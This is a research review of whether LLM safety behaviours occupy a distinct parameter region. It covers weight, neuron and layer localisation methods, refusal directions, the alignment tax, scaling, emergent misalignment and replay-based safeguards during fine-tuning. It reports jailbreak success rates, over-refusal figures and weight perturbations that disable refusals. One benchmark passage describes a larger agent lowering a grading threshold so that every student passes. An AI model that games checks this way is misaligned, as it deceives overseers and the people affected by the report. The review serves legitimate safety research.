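If safety has a region of its own, researchers should find the same region whichever harmful requests they use in the search. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this property convergent identifiability. The researchers tested four published methods for it, using models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. Each method looks for safety in a different unit: single weights, neurons, whole layers or the weights of a LoRA correction. They tested the weight-level method with both of its scoring formulas, SNIP and Wanda.

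For the methods based on weights, neurons and LoRA, the researchers repeated the search with ten datasets of harmful requests and measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of units found in every search divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose one search finds weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another finds 3, 4, 5 and 6. Two of the six weights appear in both, so the IoU is 0.33. If a third search finds 4, 5, 6 and 7, only weight 4 appears in all three, and the IoU falls to 1/7, or 0.14.

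Li and colleagues then removed the units that also mattered for ordinary instructions and measured the overlap again. The ranges cover the different models and cutoffs:

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |

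The last row leaves out Mistral-7B, where the overlap was only 0.01 before the removal and 0.001 after it.

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. However, IoU across ten searches is a strict test, because a weight missing from any one search does not count as common. Ten random regions, each with 1 percent of the weights, would almost certainly have no weight in common. With SNIP and regions of that size, the IoU in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.29, so at least 29 percent of each region appeared in all ten. The regions therefore share a core of weights, but most of that core may not be specific to safety.

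The figures for SafeNeuron show this most clearly. Utility neurons are those the model also uses for ordinary requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the same utility neurons from all ten regions lowered the IoU from 0.62 to 0.16. The IoU falls only if those neurons make up a larger share of the common core, the neurons that every search found, than of the regions as a whole. For a fall this large, about three quarters or more of the core must have been utility neurons.

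The choice of requests also affected the result. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source, and the tenth came from the original study of each method. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one by one for SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU without utility neurons by 23.7 percent, while adding one of the other nine last lowered it by 3.3 percent. In another test, each dataset covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, more similar topics produced more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77, so some of the weights in these regions may be involved in understanding the topic rather than in refusing. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

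The layer method, SafeLayer, has two stages, and Li and colleagues could reproduce the results of only the first. In the earliest layers of all four models tested, harmful and harmless requests look alike, and in the middle layers they begin to separate. Li and colleagues found this pattern with all ten datasets. The second stage is meant to locate the safety layers exactly by strengthening or weakening groups of layers and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues built their own judge, which agreed closely with human ratings. They could not reproduce the published counts, and the layers they identified differed across three sets of harmless requests.

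Li and colleagues did not repeat the search with several datasets of ordinary instructions. If regions for mathematics or translation vary just as much, the instability comes from the search methods and is little evidence about safety in particular. The researchers also note that other neurons might take over the function of a frozen region, in which case no fixed list of weights could be complete.

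### The directions in which training moves the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied changes to the weights instead of the weights themselves. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they compared three kinds of change:

- the change from the pretrained model to the aligned or safety-trained one
- the change from further training on mathematics problems
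- the change from further training on harmful answers

They found the directions along which the weights had moved most in each change and measured their overlap from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (identical).

Every pair of weight changes overlapped more than chance would predict. The pair that overlapped most was mathematics and harmful training in the aligned models, and mathematics and safety training in the safety-trained models. If safety had directions of its own, the safety and harmful changes should have overlapped most, since one builds refusals and the other breaks them down. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of training use a general "learning subspace", a set of directions in which changes to the weights have large effects on behavior.

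The researchers then tested whether they could use these directions to filter out harm. They trained models on mathematics mixed with 20 percent harmful answers and kept only part of the resulting change. When they kept half of the directions in Qwen2.5-3B, the gain in mathematics shrank from 12 percentage points to 4, and the rise in harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, shrank from 0.52 to 0.22. The filter removed about two thirds of the benefit and a little over half of the harm.

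This comparison could miss a safety direction in which the weights hardly move. In Springer and colleagues' account, a small step in a steep direction can do great harm, but such a step would not appear among the main directions. This may be why Wei and colleagues got a different result, finding a few separate ranks in Llama 2 after excluding those that matter for utility. The main directions can be shared even if a few minor ones belong mostly to safety.

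### Refusal as a direction in the model's internal states

Refusal looks more compact in a model's activations than in its weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal depended on one direction in the activations of each chat model tested. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes later work as showing that many related directions can control refusal, and that the direction for recognizing harm is separate from the one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but they shared a common core.

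Even several refusal directions are few for a model whose internal states have thousands of dimensions, which suggests that refusal itself needs little of the space. But because of superposition, a count of directions can't show how many other features share the space around refusal.

Two behaviors can have different directions even when they use the same neurons, because they can use them in different combinations. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared the direction for good reasoning with the direction for safety. The two pointed slightly away from each other, so strengthening reasoning tended to weaken safety. The effect was small but consistent. Two directions can easily be at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, but ordinary training on reasoning does nothing in particular to keep them that way.

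### Importance does not measure space

Wei and colleagues' scores estimate how much the model's behavior would change without a given weight, which is different from how much the weight stores. Their result therefore doesn't show that safety takes up 3 percent of the model.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 1,000 weights and multiplies the total by one more weight. Setting that last weight to zero erases the whole result. If all 1,000 contributions have the same sign, the last weight's SNIP score equals the sum of theirs, though it stores no more than any other single weight. Conversely, if a model has two copies of a rule and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant even though together they take up twice the necessary room.

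Real models contain weights like the last one in this example. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) studied individual weights whose removal ruins a model. Setting these weights to zero in OLMo-1B multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 3,600. This damage does not show that the model's knowledge of English is stored in those weights.

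Training a model's most important weights can be a poor way to teach it something new. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights with the highest scores in their search, accuracy on science questions fell from 61 percent to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 61 percent to 64 percent.

The reported size of a safety region also depends on where researchers set the cutoff. Wei and colleagues compared methods that removed less than 3 percent of the weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* stops after removing about 3 percent, but it targets weights linked to harmful answers. If the cutoff measured size, harmfulness would also take up about 3 percent of a model. In Mistral-7B, this pruning cut unsafe answers from 22.8 to 1.2 percent but raised over-refusal from 23 to 46 percent.

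Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, found large effects from changing even fewer weights. They score each weight by multiplying its effect on safety by an estimate of how much it is likely to vary. Adding noise to the top 1 percent of weights in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate from 15.3 to 59.1 percent. Noise in a random 1 percent raised it only to 15.6 percent, and noise in the weights selected by four older scoring methods raised it to 37.6 percent at most. The methods therefore rank different weights highest, even within one model.

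Qi and colleagues' results for two model sizes give another reason not to assume that the important weights are the ones that store what safety training taught. Adding noise to the top 0.1 percent of weights raised the attack success rate to 42.4 percent in Llama-3-8B and 44.2 percent in Llama-3-70B, from similar starting points. That share is about 8 million weights in the smaller model and 70 million in the larger one. If the important weights simply stored safety training, the larger model should have needed a much smaller share of its weights for a similar set of refusals.

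### Shortage or interference?

If a small set of weights carries most of what is specific to safety, safety needs little capacity, which is evidence against the idea that models lack room for it. Safety could still be fragile, because changing those few weights can disable many refusals at once. Qi and colleagues' comparison shows that random changes seldom do this. Fine-tuning might, for the reasons Springer and colleagues give in their account of curvature.

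If safety mostly shares its weights with other abilities, interference can damage refusals even in a model with plenty of unused capacity. Yan and colleagues observed such a conflict in Qwen3-32B. When they switched on step-by-step reasoning, the model's mathematics accuracy rose from 12 to 43 percent, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 23 percent. The weights were identical in both modes, so new learning can't have displaced the refusals.

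The evidence fits interference better than shortage, but crowding could still be one cause of the sharing. If it were the main cause, larger models should keep safety and utility further apart. Li and colleagues' results allow one comparison, between two sizes of Llama 2. With SNIP and regions of 1 percent, removing the utility weights lowered the IoU by about a third in both models, from 0.29 to 0.20 with 7 billion parameters and from 0.28 to 0.19 with 13 billion. This gives no sign that the larger model separates safety and utility better, but the two models differ less than twofold in size. A stronger test would repeat the search across a model family with a much wider range of sizes.

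## Comparisons across model sizes and amounts of pretraining

If capabilities and safety behaviors compete for limited parameters, safety training should reduce a small model's capabilities more than a large one's, and the small model should lose its safety behaviors more easily. Researchers have measured how much safety training reduces capabilities and how safe models of different sizes are, but far fewer have compared how quickly models of different sizes lose the effects of the same safety training.

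### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers train it to be safe or to follow human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found such a loss on some public language tests when they trained InstructGPT. Mixing pretraining updates into the preference training greatly reduced the loss. This added no parameters, so the model evidently had room for most of the lost capability alongside the new behavior.

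In the same year, according to Canale's summary, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training lowered the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. The capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts this pattern, but Canale also cites an earlier study in which the loss on one language test did not depend on model size.

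Later work mostly treats the alignment tax as ordinary forgetting. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, note a widely held view that forgetting is "not simply a deficit in memory capacity" but a disturbance of existing parameters. They sorted pairs of answers into four groups by how strongly the model already favored one answer, then trained on each group separately. Training on the group with the weakest prior preferences lowered general capability by 0.08 points, and training on the group with the strongest lowered it by 0.84. Both improved the model's agreement with human preferences by 3.33 points. Even the larger loss is small, but the tenfold difference came from the choice of data.

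Safety training can also reduce the capability of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that it restored refusals in such models but made their reasoning less accurate. This loss isn't inevitable, since adding worked reasoning about risky requests in *Safety Mid-Training* raised the capability of a 4-billion-parameter model.

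### What rises up to 4 billion parameters

*aiXamine*, which covers 121 models, is the source of the conjecture that models below about 4 billion parameters lack the capacity for safety principles. The evidence is an overall score that averages nine areas, including factual accuracy, secure code and privacy. In the Qwen3.5 family, this score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, and then only to 76.3 at 27 billion. The separate scores tell a different story:

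| Model | Overall | Factual accuracy | Resisting jailbreaks | Safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 32.0 | 54.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 71.5 | 99.5 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 33.2 | 53.5 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 97.0 |
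| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 72.1 | 47.8 | 94.1 |

The last column measures how well a model handles harmful content, mostly in direct requests. In each family, the smallest model in the table scores higher than the two larger ones. Resistance to jailbreaks falls as models get larger in Gemma and Llama. The overall score rises with size largely because larger models know more, so the rise is little evidence of whether safety behaviors need parameter capacity.

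Very small models may get some of these safety scores because they can't write anything harmful enough to count. In the Qwen3.5 family, the jailbreak score jumps from 62.8 to 98.6 between 2 and 4 billion parameters, while the safety alignment score drops from 96.3 to 85.2. These abrupt changes in opposite directions look more like a difference in training or settings than a gradual effect of size, although *aiXamine* treats the models in each family as sharing the same post-training.

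Training can change safety far more than size does. DeepSeek made a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B by training it on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored 73.4 on safety alignment and the original scored 96.6, a bigger gap than any between sizes in the table. *aiXamine* emphasizes a larger fall, from 56.9 to 2.6, on classification tasks with misleadingly altered text. Guessing should score well above 2.6 on such tasks, so the distilled model may often have failed to answer in the expected form.

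### Larger models under attack

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and found no general relation between size and attack success rate. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger models were more vulnerable in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families.

This comparison uses each model's worst result on each dataset across several kinds of attack, some of which supply the opening words of the model's answer. The ranking therefore reflects how well a model withstands a determined attacker more than how often it refuses plain requests.

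The study also compares models of the same size. Two versions of Qwen3-Next share a base model, but the one trained to reason was much safer than the one trained to answer directly. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 7.9 to 58.6 percent, despite the model's 70 billion parameters.

Switching on step-by-step reasoning made the larger of two Qwen3 models less safe than the smaller one. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 8.8 to 15.6 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.0 to 21.9 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. These figures count a response as unsafe if the written reasoning is harmful, even when the final answer is a refusal. If only final answers count, the rates with reasoning are 11.5 percent for the smaller model and 13.3 percent for the larger, and the larger model's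 rate still rises more.

### When a more capable agent finds the loophole

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Each of its 40 scenarios sets a performance target that the agent can't reach honestly, or can reach more easily by breaking a rule. Each scenario has two versions of the instructions, for a total of 80 cases.

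The researchers compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families:

| Comparison | Same outcome | Larger model worse | Larger model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 66 | 10 (12.5%) | 4 (5.0%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27B and Max-Preview | 66 | 1 (1.2%) | 13 (16.2%) |

The 10 to 4 split for gpt-oss could easily be chance. If the larger model were equally likely to be better or worse in each case, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 0.2 percent for the Qwen split of 13 to 1. These calculations treat the cases as independent, but they aren't, because each scenario appears twice. Still, the evidence that gpt-oss gets worse with size is much weaker than the evidence that Qwen gets better.

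One case involving two gpt-oss models is hard to explain by limited parameter capacity in either. The agent had to grade students and report a pass rate of at least 85 percent. The 20-billion-parameter model ran the grading program, got 71 percent and stopped. The 120-billion-parameter model read the program's code, found that it could change the passing grade, and lowered it until every student passed. The smaller model behaved better because it didn't look for the loophole.

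### How safety effort grows with size

Canale, an independent researcher, measured how much training it takes to correct a fault in models of different sizes. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the targets and the rules for interpreting the results in advance. The analysis fits a power law:

B = a × N^α

In the formula B = aN^α, B is the computation needed to correct the fault, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast B grows with model size. If a model becomes ten times larger and α is 1, B also grows tenfold and stays the same share of a compute budget that grows in proportion to the model. If α is 0.48, B grows only threefold (10^0.48 ≈ 3), so its share of that budget falls to about 30 percent of its earlier value. If α is 1.5, B grows about 32-fold and its share more than triples. An exponent between 0 and 1 therefore means that a larger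 model takes more computation to correct, but the increase is less than proportional to its size.

Canale trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same LoRA rank at every size. The measure was the number of training examples each run needed to bring a fault below a fixed rate while keeping MMLU accuracy within 2 points of its starting value.

| Fault | Target rate | Exponent | Interval |
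|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Choosing a risky disposition, such as seeking power | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The first two exponents are clearly below 1. The third, for sycophancy, could be above or below 1 because its interval includes 1. Two extra runs at the largest size lowered the estimate to 0.83, but the interval still includes 1.

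Larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers and risky dispositions. A tenfold increase in size cut the number to about 9 percent of its previous value for false answers and 30 percent for dispositions. The figure for false answers is misleading because larger models started much closer to the target. Before any correction, the rate of false answers was 53 percent in the smallest model and 12 percent in the largest. When Canale instead measured how long it took to halve each model's own starting rate, the scaling exponent for false answers rose to 0.57 and became undetermined. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under the same check.

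Most of the advantage also came from the smaller models. The exponents fitted to models with at least 7 billion parameters were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions, and the slope seemed to approach 1 at the largest sizes. The effort may therefore grow about as fast as model size among very large models.

The best evidence for a shortage of capacity in this study comes from the smallest models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model met its target in only one of six runs on these two faults, because it lost capability during correction. In a repeat with Qwen3 models, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, met neither target. This pattern resembles the tax that Bai and colleagues found, but in much smaller models. The result may also reflect the training method, since the LoRA correction was larger relative to the smallest model, with nearly 2 percent as many parameters as that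 model but only 0.3 percent as many as the largest.

Small models may need more examples for the same reason they need more exposures to learn rare facts, as in Gu and colleagues' thresholds. But Canale used two-option questions to measure how hard a behavior is to teach, not how easily the model loses it afterwards. Canale also states that the experiments did not test whether corrections use up capability.

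### Does the tax disappear when scores are divided by width?

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) makes a stronger claim about capacity. Among eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.989, but it became +0.963 when Amin divided both scores by the model's width. Amin concludes that the conflict comes from too narrow an output layer, and that wider models reduce or remove it.

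Dividing scores by model width can produce this reversal by itself. Suppose three invented models have relative widths of 1, 2 and 4. Their common-sense scores are 30, 40 and 50, and their truthfulness scores are 25, 23 and 21, so the correlation is exactly −1. Dividing by width gives 30, 20 and 12.5 for common sense and 25, 11.5 and 5.25 for truthfulness. Both sets of scores now fall steeply as width increases, so the correlation becomes +0.99 even though the models' answers are the same.

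The scores have little effect on the correlation because both are divided by model width, which grows much faster than they do. If every model scored 40 on one test and 30 on the other, dividing by width would still give a perfect correlation of +1. Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing denominator can create a false correlation, and so relies on other evidence for the bottleneck.

Amin measured the similarity between the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's average internal states for reasoning prompts and for truthfulness prompts. The similarity fell from 0.725 before the output layer to 0.639 after it, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. But two kinds of prompt can produce similar states without the model answering either kind correctly, so the higher similarity does not show that a wider layer makes a model more truthful.

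Amin's "alignment tax" also differs from the one Bai and colleagues measured. Amin's models are base models without safety training, so that training can't have caused the fall in truthfulness. Larger models may score worse because they have learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. The size at which the two scores stop conflicting varies about 60-fold between families, from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon, and the conflict never appears in Phi or Qwen3. Amin attributes this largely to better training data, but notes that other parts of the training changed too.

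### Why these comparisons don't isolate size

Models of different sizes usually differ in at least three other ways:

- **Data.** Developers may choose different data for each size. Even with identical data, a smaller model sees more tokens per parameter.
- **Distillation.** Small models often learn from the answers of larger ones. They can inherit safe behavior this way, or lose it, as the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did.
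- **Developer effort.** A company may spend more on safety for its flagship model, or for a small model that it releases openly. Li and colleagues warn that safety data, methods and effort are not comparable across their 32 models.

The two models in each family of the agent benchmark are only presumed to have had the same training, and the developer has not published the larger Qwen model's weights. Canale's study controls the corrective training but not the pretraining, because the Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size.

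The Pythia models would allow a cleaner test because they span a wide range of sizes and were trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers could train the models until they all refused equally often, fine-tune them on the same harmless data, and track refusals alongside skills learned just as recently. They would need to try several learning rates, because a rate that suits one size may damage another. The closest evidence is Ji and colleagues' experiment with unsafe fine-tuning data, in which larger models lost safety faster at first.

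### More pretraining in the same number of parameters

Researchers can also hold size constant and vary the amount of pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. The paper calls this effect catastrophic overtraining and attributes it to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning, as pretraining continues.

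This fits the prediction that a more tightly packed model is more fragile. Similarly, Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama models reverted faster when they had more pretraining. But both versions of OLMo-1B had probably run out of storage long before they reached 2.3 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit for each of those tokens. Another 0.7 trillion tokens could hardly make the model fuller, though they could change how sensitive the stored information is to changes in the weights.

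The benchmarks measured capability, not refusals. If longer pretraining makes all of a model's abilities easier to damage, that doesn't explain why safety behaviors would be lost first. Researchers could test whether they are by giving both versions the same safety training and comparing what each loses under later fine-tuning.

### Limiting the room for change

Researchers can vary how much a model is able to change during fine-tuning by adjusting the LoRA rank. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, used this to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Cundy proposed that a low-rank update can't hold a detailed new skill, so fine-tuning more easily strengthens a general "bad character" that the model already contains and that would write insecure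 code.

If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because a very low rank would leave too little room to learn anything and a very high one would leave enough to learn the coding habit by itself. Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, these ranks would add 0.1 to 25 percent as many parameters as the matrix has. The model fitted the insecure code better with every increase in rank, while misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

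The evidence for the peak is weak. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Above rank 192, Cundy had to store the model in 4 bits to fit it into memory, so precision changed over the same ranks where misalignment fell. Models that learned the task better also answered more often in code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent rather than misaligned.

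Cundy did not have enough computer memory to train all the weights, but *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full training in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. After training on the same insecure code, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned with LoRA at rank 32, compared with 0.3 percent when all the weights were trained. The two methods used different learning rates, but the result, like Cundy's, suggests that a model with more room to change can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

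This holds for insecure code but not for openly harmful data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all of a model's weights on bad medical advice, giving it as much room to change as possible, about a fifth of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports the effect under full fine-tuning, with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Limited room can therefore affect how far misaligned behavior spreads, but the behavior can also spread when room isn't limited.

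## Protection by rehearsing safety examples

If a model at full capacity loses its refusals to make room for new learning, then keeping them should make it worse at something else. Developers can test this by fine-tuning two copies of the model on the same new task and mixing safety examples into the data for only one, a form of replay. Comparing the two copies shows any loss in performance from keeping the refusals.

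In Gu and colleagues' knapsack theory, refusals become worth storing again once the fine-tuning data contain them. The model would then keep its refusals, and would lose something else only if it had no spare capacity.

### Supplied answers and output matching

The simplest kind of replay pairs each safety prompt with a safe answer and trains on it like any other example. Another kind, output matching, records how the original model scores every possible next token and penalizes the fine-tuned model for moving away from those scores. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, put both into one loss:

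loss = CE(task) + β × CE(replay) + α × MSE(replay)

- CE(task) is the usual next-token error (cross-entropy) on the new task.
- CE(replay) is the same error on the supplied safe answers.
- MSE(replay) is the mean squared difference between the two models' token scores, measured along the same safe answers.

If the original model gives two tokens scores of 5 and 3, and the fine-tuned model gives them 4 and 4, each squared difference is 1, so the mean is also 1. The scores determine the token probabilities, so a model that matches the scores also matches the probabilities. Setting β or α to 1 or 0 switches the corresponding part of the loss on or off.

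The two signals have different targets. Suppose the original model refuses a certain kind of request 60 percent of the time. Training on supplied refusals pushes that rate toward 100 percent. Output matching holds it near 60 percent, so it preserves the original model's faults along with its safe behavior.

### Three tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples plus the same 500 replay examples, made up of 350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless requests that looked suspicious. They trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter for each task and merged it into the model before starting the next.

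The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of requests refused in a hard set of harmless ones.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
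| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Compared with the original Mistral, supplied answers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Output matching lowered the ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. The original model complied with about half of the harmful requests, so most of that compliance remained after output matching.

Llama started out far more cautious, with an over-refusal rate of 72 percent. Without replay, that rate fell to 11 percent as the model became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. On an easier set of harmless requests, supplied answers raised over-refusal from 4.8 to 24.9 percent, while it was 4.5 percent with output matching.

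Replay hardly reduced performance on the new tasks. Mistral's code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, up from 9.8 in the original model. The models trained with replay also lost slightly less performance on the earlier tasks, at most 1.2 points on average compared with 2.3 without replay.

Without replay, Llama's final ASR depended heavily on the order of the tasks, ranging from 19.6 to 52.1 percent across all six possible orders. The model trained on the same 15,000 examples each time, so the total amount of new material can't explain this range. After training on the science questions, Llama's ASR was only 10.4 percent when they came first but averaged 47.7 percent when they came last. With both replay signals, its ASR stayed at or below 2.1 percent in every order.

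Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked whether the replay runs were safer only because they included more training steps. Runs with the same number of steps but no replay loss ended within 3.3 points of the ordinary runs. A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, with one task order, showed the same contrast between the two signals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared replay with SafeLoRA, an earlier method that projects weight changes onto directions associated with safety training. Applied to the finished Llama models, SafeLoRA lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 38.3 to 20.3 percent but raised over-refusal from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. The ASR was still well above the original model's 5.8 percent, a level that output matching had maintained. On Mistral, SafeLoRA left the ASR at 72.4 percent, slightly higher than with no protection. The comparison is unfair, though, because they did not tune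 SafeLoRA's threshold for each model. In one Mistral run, a stricter threshold lowered the ASR from 77.5 to 50.4 percent. They also did not measure task scores after the projection, so its effect on the new tasks is unknown.

A model can become safer without keeping its original way of refusing. In Mistral, the internal direction associated with refusal rotated about as far with supplied answers as with no replay (cosine similarities to the original of 0.72 and 0.74), but the ASR was 1 percent with supplied answers and 70 percent with no replay. In Llama, removing this direction eliminated 71 percent of refusals after output matching but only 6 percent after training on supplied answers. Training on supplied answers may therefore have given the model a partly new way to refuse, though the refusals could also depend on another direction or layer that the experiment did not examine.

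### How many examples it takes

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so a customer usually doesn't have the original examples to replay. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model generate its own examples instead. For each of 38 areas, such as weapons or privacy, they prompted the model to repeat a request it had once refused and then to answer that request. When a separate safety classifier flagged an answer as unsafe, they replaced the answer with a refusal.

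A tenth of the training examples were safety examples, and the total number of examples stayed fixed. Compared with fine-tuning without safety examples, this reduced harmful answers, averaged over five tasks, from 6.3 to 0.6 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 45.5 to 13.7 percent in Mistral-7B. OLMo 2's original safety data is public, so it could be compared directly with safety examples the model generated itself. The generated examples worked about as well, with 0.5 percent harmful answers compared with 0.6 percent for the originals.

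A larger share of safety examples was often worse. After training on the math problems in GSM8K, Llama gave harmful answers to 0.86 percent of one set of jailbreaks when the share was 10 percent, but to 8.07 percent when it was 30 percent. Without replay, the rate was about 23 percent. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples add noise, but they did not test this explanation. We would not expect this result from a shortage of capacity for refusals, because the larger share gave the model more training on refusals and fewer task examples to learn.

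In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) varied the number of safety examples instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples. The ASR was about 58 percent with no safety examples, 27.4 percent with 150, 8.7 percent with 500 and 7.1 percent with 1,000. Most of the benefit came from the first 500, equal to 2.5 percent of the number of instructions. Over-refusal rose as they added more.

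Repairing a model after fine-tuning can take even less safety data. The repair described earlier used 10 examples, and Guo and colleagues found that 50 safety examples restored refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary ones. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. They chose it from 256 candidates with an optimization method and trained on it for ten passes. Models fine-tuned on harmless tasks returned to their original ASR or lower, and their scores on the new tasks changed by at most 0.3 points. These results strengthen the case that the knowledge behind refusals survives fine-tuning.

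### Why the choice of examples matters

Pham and colleagues sorted safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Refusals of harmful requests protected the model best, and drawing examples evenly from different kinds of harm also helped. With 150 examples, the attack success rate was 27.4 percent when the examples were chosen at random, 23.4 percent when they were balanced across kinds of harm, and 20.4 percent when they were balanced and included only refusals. With 1,000 examples, the gap between random examples and balanced refusals was less than 1 percentage point.

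A poor choice can do more harm than having no safety examples at all. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks and added 1 percent of safety data, or roughly 70 to 100 examples. These came from one of two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the average ASR:

| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
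| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

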